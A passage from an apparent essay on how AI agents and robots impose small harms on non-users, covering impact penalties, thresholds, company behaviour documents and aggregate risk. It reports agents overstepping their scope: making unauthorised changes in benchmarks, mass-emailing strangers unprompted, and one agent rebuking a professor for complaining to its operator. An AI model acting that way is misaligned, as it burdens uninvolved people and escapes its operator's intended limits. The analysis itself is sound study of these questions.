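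Their experiments show the same pattern. Two agents each need the only key to a factory. If the first agent ignores the second, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. Putting the key back lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by 90, so the first agent returns it once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first.

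A higher coefficient isn't always better. In another example, an agent's shortest path crosses the garden of someone who minds this a lot. The agent walks around if the owner's coefficient is 1, but if it is 10, the agent builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces a third agent to walk around as well.

This method needs much more information than Turner's. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how to find out what real people value, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. An agent that phones a shop would have to guess how much the shopkeeper minds, and we hoped a threshold would make that guess unnecessary.

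### Penalties and thresholds

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a threshold. If the delivery in the flowerpot example were worth ten times as much, the rewards would be 10 for the shortcut and 8 for the detour, or 9.63 and 7.97 after the same penalties, so the robot would knock over the pot. A rule that forbids any action with a scaled penalty above 0.3 would rule out the shortcut whatever the delivery was worth.

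Tingvall and Lie describe the same difference in road building in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*. In their view, setting a level of risk in advance would make safety a condition that the road system has to meet, rather than one factor in a cost-benefit calculation.

A threshold keeps a user's gains from outweighing a non-user's loss, but on its own it treats scaled penalties of 0.01 and 0.29 alike, so the robot would have no reason to choose the gentler action. It would also stop a robot from damaging the flowerpot even to deliver a defibrillator. Combining a threshold with a penalty, as the Munich planner does, solves the first problem but not the second.

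How strict a threshold can be depends on what happens if the machine does nothing. A car on a motorway can't simply stop, so its limit has to be soft, and its planner needs a way to choose when every path exceeds that limit. In a test that added a limit of one in a hundred thousand to the baseline planner, the car still exceeded it in about 3 percent of planning steps. An agent that is about to phone a shop can nearly always refrain, so its limit can be absolute unless it has already involved someone. If a shop is holding a kettle that the user no longer wants, the agent should probably call once more to say so, even if it has used up its allowance.

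Some systems block an agent's actions when they are hard to reverse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions one called POLAR. This approach makes sense for deleting files but is less suitable for phone calls. A shopkeeper can't get back the two minutes she spends on a call, so a strict version would block every call.

### Side effects in language-model agents

The grid worlds had only a few squares and objects. Agents built on language models work with other people's inboxes and calendars, and researchers now test their side effects more directly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked whether the agent had made any others. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting to 11am might also invite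 partners outside the company.

The agents did something unauthorised in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, and in 7.6 percent of runs people outside the organisation could see it. Even among successful runs, 12.8 percent included an unauthorised change. The rate varied from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Each model tried each task only once. Several developers have since released newer models, so the ranking may already be out of date.

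Vague requests caused the most trouble. If a user asked an agent to forward Alice's email and two emails matched, its instructions required it to ask which one, but in 38.8 percent of such runs the agents acted without asking. *Small agents should know what their tools do* found a similar problem when it trained small models and tested them on new tasks with an ambiguous contact, as none had learned to ask. As a result, a non-user may receive a message intended for somebody else.

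In a smaller test with three models, requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent but also lowered the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

The benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* measures whether the user authorised an action, not whether the action is acceptable to the people it affects. If a user tells an agent to email the woman about schools, the agent can do so and get a perfect score. The paper also states that the benchmark doesn't measure how much harm an action does, so a stray comment on a ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong customer. The benchmark can test whether an agent stays within its instructions, but a de minimis threshold also needs a measure of how large the harm is.

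Another approach is to have a second model review the first one's actions. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested such reviewers on long computer tasks that contained known mistakes. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 24.1 percent of the mistakes that were bad side effects, and Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 12.1 percent. Both correctly labelled more than 75 percent of critical mistakes. The reviewers may have noticed some of the side effects but put them in the wrong category. Even so, an operator who relied on them to count side effects would get a figure that was far too low.

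### When the average person can step aside

Delivery robots already share pavements with people who haven't ordered anything. *Robots Among Us*, based on observations and interviews, found that pedestrians tend to walk around the robots or change direction to avoid a collision. This delays most people by about a second.

Someone in a wheelchair may have no way around a robot that stops in a kerb ramp. FreightWaves' *Socializing the autonomous robot* reports that the University of Pittsburgh paused tests of Starship's robots after a student said one had trapped her in a kerb ramp. The robots apparently waited in the ramps to cross the street. Policy Options, describing what seems to be the same incident in 2019, quotes a woman who was sitting in the street because a robot was blocking her way onto the pavement.

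An operator might let its robots delay pedestrians by up to three seconds on average. If 99 people lose one second each and a wheelchair user loses 60, the average is 1.59 seconds, well within the limit. Applying the limit to each person is better, but it still fails if the software estimates everyone's delay from how quickly a walking adult can step aside. The length of the delay also doesn't reflect the danger to the wheelchair user, who is waiting among cars. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls patterns of harm with a common feature "risk hot spots" and describes them as especially problematic when the risk falls on vulnerable groups.

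The Munich planner has a milder version of this problem. It distinguishes people in vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, but it deliberately ignores age. It therefore assigns the same harm value to a frail 80-year-old man and a healthy 20-year-old woman in the same collision. Ignoring age has a good reason behind it, since few people want cars to rank them by personal characteristics, but it means the limit allows a larger real risk to the person who is more easily hurt.

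One way to protect people who differ from the average is to judge an action by its effect on whoever it leaves worst off. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compare this rule with two others, using agents that take turns playing with a doll. If the first agent is designed to improve the average outcome for the others, it leaves the doll close to most of them. If it is designed to improve the worst outcome, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. If it is designed only to avoid making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it found it. But the worst-case rule can protect wheelchair users from a delivery robot only if the robot's designers have thought of them.

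A simpler solution is to forbid robots to stop on kerb ramps. Like the American rule on artificial voices, this rule would apply regardless of the size of the effect. The robot would only have to recognise a ramp, not predict who will come along or how long they can wait. The rule wouldn't prevent every obstruction, though. In West Hollywood in September 2025, Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, filmed a robot that he says repeatedly blocked the path of his mobility scooter. Harter (2025), in *A delivery robot's crash with a disabled man sparks controversy*, reports that the robot kept swerving in front of him and then braked suddenly, and they collided.

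Such robots can also help bystanders. Gioino (2026), in *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes*, reports that Coco, a delivery company, will share what its robots detect with an app that warns blind pedestrians about obstacles. If we simply add up gains and losses, these warnings could outweigh the harm from a few blocked ramps. A threshold would not allow that trade-off, and the people who benefit from the warnings are mostly not the people whom the blocked ramps leave stuck in the road.

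Chicago, which has about 100 delivery robots, lets residents report problems that an average would not show. According to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, the city added a category for the robots to its complaints line, and the pilot programme will end after May 2027 unless the City Council renews it.

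## What AI agents have done to non-users, and what their written rules say

The woman who gets an email about schools is an invented example, but since late 2025 AI agents have sent well over two thousand real emails to people who weren't expecting them. Journalists and recipients have documented three cases in enough detail to show what instructions the agents had, how people reacted and what the operators did in response.

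### Thanks from a machine

Sage, a non-profit, runs AI Village, a project in which AI agents get computers, email accounts and a group chat and spend hours a day pursuing a broad goal. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was "Do random acts of kindness." Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you emails to famous programmers.

One of them was Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's public logs. The agent found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It sent him the message 15 minutes after thanking the creator of Python. Filling in the form and pressing "send" took it about six minutes, no faster than a person would have been. The message ended with a notice warning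 Pike that he was dealing with an AI system and that the project published all conversations with it by default.

Pike responded with a furious public post, in which he wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

In November the team had reported an earlier burst of email from the project, in which four other Claude agents sent about 300 messages in two weeks to charities and games journalists. Most of the messages contained errors, and many presumably reached nobody because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

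After Pike's post, Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, explained that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and probably should have done so sooner. He also thought the emails would waste very little of anyone's time. This is a de minimis defence, and he is probably right about the time, since a thank-you note takes perhaps half a minute to read and needs no answer. But Pike objected to what AI companies do to the planet and to society, and to being thanked by their machines, rather than to lost time, so limiting the length of the email wouldn't have helped.

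Willison thinks that contacting a stranger should remain a human decision, and that letting agents write to real people without human review was a worse mistake than the factual errors. With review, someone at Sage would also have to spend time on each message, which would restore some of the reciprocity lost when software writes the email. He also criticises signing the emails with the model's name. Some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

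Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* quotes Binksmith's view that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important". The researchers behind the Reddit experiment defended themselves in a similar way. Like them, Sage could have used volunteers. Its agents would still have had to decide what to do for people who had agreed to receive acts of kindness from software.

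### Questions for 2,150 strangers

In February 2026 Jack Parnell, a software developer in England, asked ColonistOne, an agent that runs on a Claude model, to market TheColony.ai, a social media platform for AI agents. He gave it more freedom than most operators would, because he wanted it to have "creative autonomy". It had its own email address, and he didn't stop it from emailing people. According to Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*, it sent 2,150 emails between 1 June and 3 September.

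About 50 of these pitched stories to journalists. Almost all the others went to researchers in fields such as ecology and philosophy, and didn't look much like marketing. In each, the agent described a problem from its own work and asked whether it had just reinvented a result from the researcher's field and what it should read. Parnell called this "rather unexpected".

About 60 researchers replied. Some answered the questions in detail, and Parnell mentions friendships, while others were angry or told the agent not to email again. Fewer than 3 percent of the emails to researchers got a reply. By comparison, over a third of the people in Manhattan who received a pointless questionnaire from Langer and colleagues responded. We don't know what the silent researchers thought, and their silence, like that of the people in Milgram's queues, doesn't show that they didn't mind.

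One professor contacted Parnell directly to discuss the emails. The agent then emailed the professor to criticise this as the wrong way to escalate the matter. Sending that email is hard to defend even if it took ten seconds to read, because someone who goes to the operator about an agent's emails presumably doesn't want another one from the agent.

The case has no clear remedy. The emails stopped after 3 September, but the agent's notes contain no decision to stop and no instruction from Parnell to do so. The cap of 50 emails a day was more than twice the agent's average of about 23. Most of these details come from the agent's written answers to an interviewer, which are hard to check because its detailed session logs disappear after 30 days.

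### Forty emails to one professor

The agents on iLands had a financial reason to write to strangers. People use the platform to create agents that sell services online, and an agent's earnings can pay for the computing power it needs to keep running. In September 2026 the agents filled inboxes with unsolicited offers. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists several, including offers to check the facts in an article for $20 and to describe what exposed surveillance cameras had recorded. One agent complained about getting a cold email from an anonymous stranger who wanted it to work for nothing.

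Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University who writes about AI consciousness and welfare, estimated that he got 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. Some only asked questions, but most asked for a donation or offered work for pay.

Kaixin Tang, the founder of iLands, apologised to Sebo. Tang said a review had found no platform instruction or human coordination behind the emails, but that the burden on recipients was "just as real". Sebo received forty emails and, if the review was right, no one had decided that he should get that many.

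iLands then added a link that lets people unsubscribe from all its agents at once. Tang also promised to keep working on rate limits and on ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person. The link is better than relying on each agent to remember who has refused, since one click covers them all, but people can use it only after they have received at least one email.

### An agreement without the non-user

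The companies that make the models underlying these agents publish documents describing how they want the models to behave. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, assigns a level of authority to each instruction. Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, but users and developers can override a user-level default if they do so explicitly.

OpenAI added principles for agents in September 2025, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record. In the version from that October, OpenAI (2025) requires the assistant and the user to share a clear understanding of the agent's scope of autonomy. The scope defines:

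- which sub-goals the agent may pursue;
- which side effects are acceptable, such as spending time or money or using data, and how to trade them off;
- when the agent must stop and ask.

OpenAI suggests storing the scope in a record with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant checks that it has understood the dates and the area, and that it may spend up to $4,000.

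This procedure obtains real consent, but only from the user. If a user and an agent agree that phoning shops is an acceptable side effect, they agree to take up shopkeepers' time without asking the shopkeepers. The suggested record has a field for the user's money but none for other people's time. The user or the assistant could add a limit under "additional details", but only if one of them thinks of it.

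OpenAI also warns against a scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, since they might get into the habit of confirming everything. So the Model Spec contains something like a de minimis threshold, below which the agent needn't ask the *user*. But an action that is trivial for the user, such as emailing a stranger, can still be a nuisance for somebody else.

OpenAI's rules on side effects offer non-users more protection. Under these rules, the assistant should prefer approaches that are "minimally disruptive" to both users and non-users and, when possible, easy to reverse. It should also keep each action proportionate to the goal. The side effects OpenAI lists include sending emails, buying tickets and deleting files.

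Unlike a threshold, a preference for minimal disruption only compares the available options, so it can rule out a tiny imposition and permit a large one. If a shop lists its stock online, the preference rules out even a ten-second phone call. If the least disruptive way to find a rare kettle is to phone forty shops, the preference allows all forty calls, and only the requirement of proportionality could forbid them. To apply that requirement, the agent has to weigh the kettle's value against forty shopkeepers' time, and a de minimis threshold avoids that kind of weighing.

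OpenAI flatly prohibits one kind of contact. If a user is having difficulties with a peer, the assistant may suggest how to approach the peer, but it may "in no circumstances" message the peer on its own initiative to resolve the issue, however short or kind the message. This rule protects the user's control over her own affairs more than it protects the peer. If she asks the assistant to write to the peer, the prohibition no longer applies, although the peer may be just as unhappy to hear from a machine.

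### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec organised around five values, including care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

This resembles Goff's test for everyday contact in *Collins v Wilcock*. It should help with the two women in our examples, because people broadly agree that shops expect questions and private individuals don't. It helps less when software is asking, because there is no settled custom yet about whether an agent may phone a shop, let alone ask an ecologist to check its ideas.

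Another change could weaken the protection of non-users. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on authorisation. It was a root-level rule in the October 2025 version. The change makes sense when the side effects fall on the user, who may prefer a fast agent that sometimes makes a mess of her files. But if she can explicitly override the principle, she can also give up a protection meant for other people. Rules against serious harm would presumably still limit her, but not for lesser harms such as an unwanted email.

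Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples the right answer is already clear for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example showing that an agent shouldn't phone a stranger at three in the morning with a trivial question would have this problem. The criticism matters a great deal for small impositions, where nearly all the difficulty is in cases close to the threshold.

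### Interests that count and instructions that don't

Anthropic's document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, mainly users and the businesses that build on Anthropic's platform. It distinguishes them from people whose *interests* Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. The shopkeeper is a third party, so Claude should take her interests into account, but it doesn't work for her.

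When Claude might cause harm, the constitution asks it to weigh a number of factors instead of applying a limit. They include:

- how likely the harm is;
- how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect;
- whether the people who bear it have all consented;
- how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available;
- whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only contribute from a distance.

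Claude should also hold itself to a higher standard when it does something that nobody instructed it to do.

Philosophers and lawyers also use several of these factors. The list doesn't specify how much each factor counts, or how small a harm has to be before Claude can stop weighing. It also seems to have been written with dangerous requests in mind. Asking what Claude's help adds makes sense when someone wants to know how to make a poison, but it has little to do with whether Claude may take up two minutes of a shopkeeper's time.

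The constitution is much stricter about honesty. Claude shouldn't tell even white lies that most people see nothing wrong with, such as telling a friend that you love a present you dislike. This standard covers everyone Claude interacts with, including non-users. A white lie is about as close as dishonesty comes to a de minimis case, so Anthropic doesn't let Claude excuse a lie because it is small.

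An agent that follows the constitution therefore can't use some of the tricks that people rely on to make an imposition go smoothly. For example, it can't phone a shop and claim to be just around the corner so that the shopkeeper will hurry to the shelf, or promise that "this will only take a second" when it expects the call to take two minutes.

The email to Pike, sent a month before Anthropic published this version of the constitution, is harder to classify. It expressed "deep gratitude" and ended "With sincere appreciation". We don't call a person a liar for using such phrases in a routine letter without feeling anything in particular. It is less clear that readers will treat them as formulas when a model writes them, and nobody knows whether a model can be grateful. An agent that took the ban on white lies seriously might have to leave them out, even in a thank-you note.

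Anthropic is this strict about honesty because people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them, especially as the systems become more influential. A single model talks to millions of people, so its white lies would reach far more people than one person's would. The same reasoning might seem to support a strict rule for unsolicited emails, which don't have one.

The paralysis problem is probably the best answer. An agent can always avoid lying, by saying nothing if necessary, but it can hardly deal with other people without taking a little of their time.

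Anthropic also has rules for the businesses that run its models. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that a new usage policy, in force from 12 November 2026, prohibits bots disguised as humans. If businesses obey it, people who get a call or an email from one of their agents shouldn't have to wonder whether they are dealing with software.

### The stock call under both documents

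Suppose a user asks an agent whether a nearby shop has a kettle. The Model Spec and the constitution would both ordinarily let the agent phone the shop. Under the Model Spec, the call serves the user's stated goal, and it is proportionate if the shop doesn't list its stock online. Under the constitution, the harm is slight and affects only one person, and Askell and colleagues write that failing to help a user is never automatically the safe choice.

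Neither document specifies how many shops the agent may phone, how long it may keep someone talking, or whether it should act differently when shops are busy, such as on the last Saturday before Christmas. A sensible agent could probably work out that it should keep calls shorter on that day, but it would have more trouble deciding whether to phone three shops or ten.

Suppose the shopkeeper says, "Please don't call again," and the user then tells the agent to try once more in an hour. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, words that reach the assistant through a tool have no authority by default, and that presumably includes what someone says on the phone. OpenAI has a good reason for this rule, because without it anyone could use a web page to make an agent forward its user's private emails. But the rule also means that the agent has to follow the user's instruction and not the shopkeeper's.

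Claude's constitution has the same structure, since only principals' instructions carry weight. In both cases the agent can still treat the refusal as information about what the shopkeeper wants, and a considerate agent would tell the user that it shouldn't call again, but this depends on the agent's judgment. In English law, however, a refusal can make the next touch unacceptable, whether or not anyone else supports the person who refused.

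### ColonistOne's emails under both documents

ColonistOne's emails, as Parnell describes them, fairly clearly break OpenAI's Model Spec, though it doesn't govern a Claude model. Parnell asked for marketing. Asking ecologists whether a result is new wasn't part of that request and doesn't obviously follow from it, and the Model Spec forbids an assistant to pursue goals on its own in that way. Under the Spec, the scope of autonomy should also be clear to both sides, but the emails surprised him. Every scope must include a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Such a limit might have ended the emails well before September.

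Parnell could have brought the emails within the agent's scope with one sentence telling it to write to as many researchers as it liked until September, but the researchers would still have received exactly the same messages. Their only remaining protection would have been the preference for minimal disruption. The agent could have satisfied that preference better by searching the literature first, or by posting its question on a forum where researchers go to answer questions. If the search had failed and there were no such forum, the Model Spec would again give no number.

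The constitution applies more directly, because Anthropic had already published it when ColonistOne ran on a Claude model, although Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. In the emails' favour, each did very little harm, and the agent disclosed that it was an AI, as the honesty standard would require. Against them, the agent directly contacted a great many people who hadn't consented, and nobody had told it to. Acting without instructions should have made it more cautious, but the constitution doesn't specify how much more, and an agent could consider every factor it lists in good faith and still send the emails.

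When asked in the interview whether it was a spam bot, ColonistOne replied that each email went to one named researcher, was about that person's own work, asked two specific questions, sold nothing and plainly disclosed that an AI had written it. These are good reasons to think that one such email is acceptable, but they don't explain why sending 2,150 of them was.

### Judgment or explicit limits

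Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make it harder to manipulate a model into behaving badly. Even so, Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment, because situations often arise that rules don't cover, and following rules rigidly can do harm.

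It gives two further reasons. One is that Claude is highly capable, so Anthropic wants to trust it as people trust experienced professionals, who don't work from rigid checklists. The other is that training a model to follow a narrow rule could change its behavior more broadly. Askell and colleagues imagine training Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the person. Claude might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and this attitude could spread to other situations.

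A rule against emailing strangers could conceivably have a similar effect. A model that had learned to treat all strangers as off limits might fail to tell a shop that a user no longer wants the kettle set aside for them. Anthropic describes this as its current understanding of how training works, so the worry is plausible but not established.

However, the worry concerns rules that a company trains into a model. An operator can also put limits around an agent that work without any training, such as a mail server that refuses to send more than five emails a day to new addresses. Willison points out that the AI Village agents could have got around such a limit by registering for a free email account elsewhere, since they had unrestricted access to a computer. Sage therefore also had to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. An operator that restricts which websites its agents can use would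 have less need to rely on them following instructions.

The comparison with experienced professionals is also less reassuring for emails than for most other work. A professional who emails a stranger has received such emails herself and knows how tiresome they can be. Like Milgram's students, she would feel awkward about asking too often. An agent can know etiquette very well without having that experience or awkwardness to hold it back.

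OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for written rules because a public rule lets people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or what the company intended. Rules can also make up for information a model lacks, since it sees little beyond the current interaction. In the case of Sebo's inbox, if each agent could see only its own email, the fortieth could not have worked out that thirty-nine others had already written, however good its judgment.

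OpenAI describes its guidance on side effects as a decision rubric, a set of considerations for grey areas that no single mechanical rule can settle. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares the revised document to Anthropic's approach. The two companies disagree about how much to write down, but under either approach, a non-user who gets an unwanted email depends on the agent's judgment.

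Anthropic's criteria give some support to firmer limits. Askell and colleagues think rules make the most sense when errors are very harmful, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would create incentives for manipulation. A single unwanted email is not very harmful, but the three incidents are evidence that agents' judgment about contacting strangers isn't robust yet. Incentives are also a problem, at least on iLands, where people who run agents could make money by assuming that strangers will put up with a lot.

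The incidents are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody reports the cases where an agent could have emailed a stranger but didn't. The agents also had unusually vague goals, and their operators were curious to see what would happen. An agent with a narrow task, such as finding a kettle, may cause far fewer such incidents.

Sage and iLands both responded with explicit controls, which suggests that operators find them easier to apply than better judgment. But a flat ban on unsolicited email also blocks legitimate tasks. Binksmith explained that Sage gives its agents email accounts so that they can attempt real tasks such as organising events. A first email asking whether a hall is free on Saturday is unsolicited, so an agent that obeys the ban literally can't book the hall. If it makes an exception because people who rent out halls invite such questions, it is using judgment again,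 as we did when we distinguished the shopkeeper from the woman with the email.

It seems best to use fixed limits for what software can check, and judgment for the rest. Software can record whether a person has asked for no more contact and how many new people an agent has written to today, so an operator can enforce limits on both without knowing how much anyone minds. Whether a first message is reasonable depends on who the person is and why the agent is writing, which a counter can't determine.

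The scope record that OpenAI proposes could include limits of this kind. Alongside the maximum cost, it could list the maximum number of strangers to contact and the people who have already refused. These entries would protect non-users only if the user couldn't change them, since she doesn't receive the unwanted messages herself.

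## When many agents each do something small

A threshold that applies to each act or agent separately doesn't limit their combined effect. If an agent can take two minutes of a shopkeeper's time without consent, another user's agent can take two more an hour later, and the total can keep growing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that minor harmful behaviours may be tolerable in isolation but compound in the aggregate, and that inspecting a single agent may not reveal this.

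### How small risks add up

Suppose each act has a probability *p* of harming someone, and the acts are independent, so that whether one of them causes harm tells us nothing about the rest. One act is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* acts are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one harm is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If agents impose an independent one-in-a-million risk of death 100,000 times, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The table shows how this chance grows with repetition.

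| Number of acts | Chance of at least one death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.000001 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Each of these acts is below Smith's illustrative cutoff of one in five hundred thousand, so the cutoff would allow all ten million of them.

An operator could instead start from an acceptable total risk and divide it among the acts. To keep the chance of any death below 1 percent over 100,000 acts, each act may carry a risk of at most about one in ten million. But this limit depends on how often everyone acts. If people use agents ten times as much next year, the same act that is within the limit now could exceed it. The maximum acceptable risk for self-driving cars avoids this problem only because it applies to one short plan at a time and does not limit the total.

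### When copies make the same mistake

Suppose each of 100,000 copies of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death. If the copies fail independently, the chance that anyone dies is 9.5 percent. However, copies of one model may not fail independently, because they can share a flaw. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance that anyone dies falls to one in a million, but a failure kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 in both cases.

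Mistakes shared by many copies of an agent make the worst outcome much worse, even when they don't make the average outcome worse. They are also harder to repair. If one agent gets a time zone wrong and wakes a shopkeeper at three in the morning, its operator can apologise and compensate her. If every copy makes the same mistake on the same night, the operator may not have the staff or money to do this for everyone.

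Some evidence suggests that copies of the same model tend to err together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often AI agents get the same forecasting questions wrong. For agents running on the same model, the correlation between errors was about 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Ten such agents had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this equivalent number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.68, even a million copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters.

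Using different models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. However, it measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Every sensible forecaster misses a surprising outcome in the same direction, so part of this correlation may not reflect a shared flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on which models and questions an analyst chooses. Forecasting is also quite different from phoning shops. These studies are a reason not to assume that models' errors are independent, but we can't use them to estimate how often agents will make the same mistake about a stranger.

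When agents make the same judgments, their effects can also fall on the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research suggesting that systemic exclusion gets worse when many decision-makers rely on the same underlying model, as when every employer's software rejects the same applicant. With unsolicited email, the danger is that every copy of an agent decides the same professor is the best one to ask, and she gets all the questions. Something like this might help explain the forty emails that iLands agents sent to Jeff Sebo in a week.

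### What a total of 72 hours hides

When the effect is an inconvenience, the total is easier to compute because the loss is certain. If each of ColonistOne's 2,150 emails took two minutes to read, recipients spent 4,300 minutes on them, or about 72 hours, which is nearly two working weeks. At $15 an hour, that time is worth $1,075.

But nobody lost two working weeks, and most people would much rather lose two minutes than 72 hours. The sum also depends heavily on a guess about how long each recipient spent. If the typical recipient deleted the email after twenty seconds, the total is only about 12 hours. The total is also the same whether a researcher enjoyed answering or was furious, and whether the burden was spread out or fell repeatedly on one person. Forty people who each read one two-minute email lose 80 minutes in total, and so does one person who reads forty. An operator would have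 to know at least the total and the most that any one person loses, because either figure can look acceptable when the other doesn't.

Some effects are too small for anyone to notice individually. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that one press makes, but together the torturers cause severe pain. Parfit argued that each of them acts wrongly because of what they do together. Similarly, each unsolicited email might make its recipient very slightly less willing to read the next message from a stranger, including one from a person who needs help. A threshold that counts only noticeable effects would exclude this effect, however many emails agents sent.

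### The moral proxy problem

It isn't obvious that an agent should consider the combined harm of many acts, since the user who wants a kettle is responsible for only one call. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this difficulty the moral proxy problem. As long as an artificial agent can't be morally responsible for its own choices, it acts as a proxy for a human, and it is often unclear which one.

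If the agent stands in for its user, or for the kind of person who used to make the choice, we should consider each choice alone, as that person would have faced it. But a designer or regulator controls the behavior of many agents, so if the agent stands in for one of them, we should consider all the agents' choices together.

Thoma argues that this affects how cautious an agent should be. Suppose an automated rescue centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. All lives count equally, and the accidents are otherwise alike.

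Choosing the second accident would save more lives in expectation, 1.5 against 1, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Such people are risk-averse, meaning they accept a lower expected benefit to reduce the chance of a bad outcome. Now suppose a designer has to settle a hundred of these choices at once, all in the same way, and the outcomes are independent.

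| | Always choose the first accident | Always choose the second accident |
|---|---|---|
| One rescue | 1 person saved for certain | 1.5 expected, with a 50% chance of saving nobody |
| 100 rescues | 100 people saved for certain | 150 expected, with about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100 |

Thoma puts the last probability at under 0.5 percent, and an exact calculation makes it even smaller. For the designer, choosing the first accident every time seems unreasonable, because more people will almost certainly die as a result. So the designer should make the agent risk-neutral, which here means maximising the expected number of lives saved. But a user who considers only one rescue may still prefer a more cautious agent.

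The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the gamble is. If the chance of saving three people at the second accident is only 34 percent, the gamble's expected value is 1.02 lives. Over a hundred rescues, the designer would still have about a 46 percent chance of saving fewer people than by playing safe. It would take more than 30,000 rescues to bring that chance below half a percent.

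In Thoma's other main example, the risk falls on non-users. A self-driving car approaches someone stumbling by the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of killing him. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. But over 100,000 independent cases, we should expect 300 deaths if cars stay in their lanes and 200 if they change.

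Considering many choices together makes an agent bolder, but this is compatible with using the repetition formula to argue for stricter limits. A risk-neutral designer gives no extra weight to the worst outcome, but counts every expected death, including those from one-in-a-million risks, and so can't ignore a risk because it is small. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) lists ignoring very improbable outcomes as one of the attitudes that people can take to risk. If Thoma is right, a user may be allowed that attitude but a designer is not. The designer could still set a threshold below which an agent doesn't need consent, but would have to count the risks that fall below it.

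### Objections and replies

Sometimes users would prefer to be bound by a common rule. If owners can set their cars to favour their own passengers, everyone may choose that setting even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. A designer who imposes an altruistic setting then gives each owner what she wants. Thoma accepts this but points out that the rescue and driving examples differ from this one because their outcomes are independent, so a cautious user gains nothing in her own case from making everyone else's agent risk-neutral.

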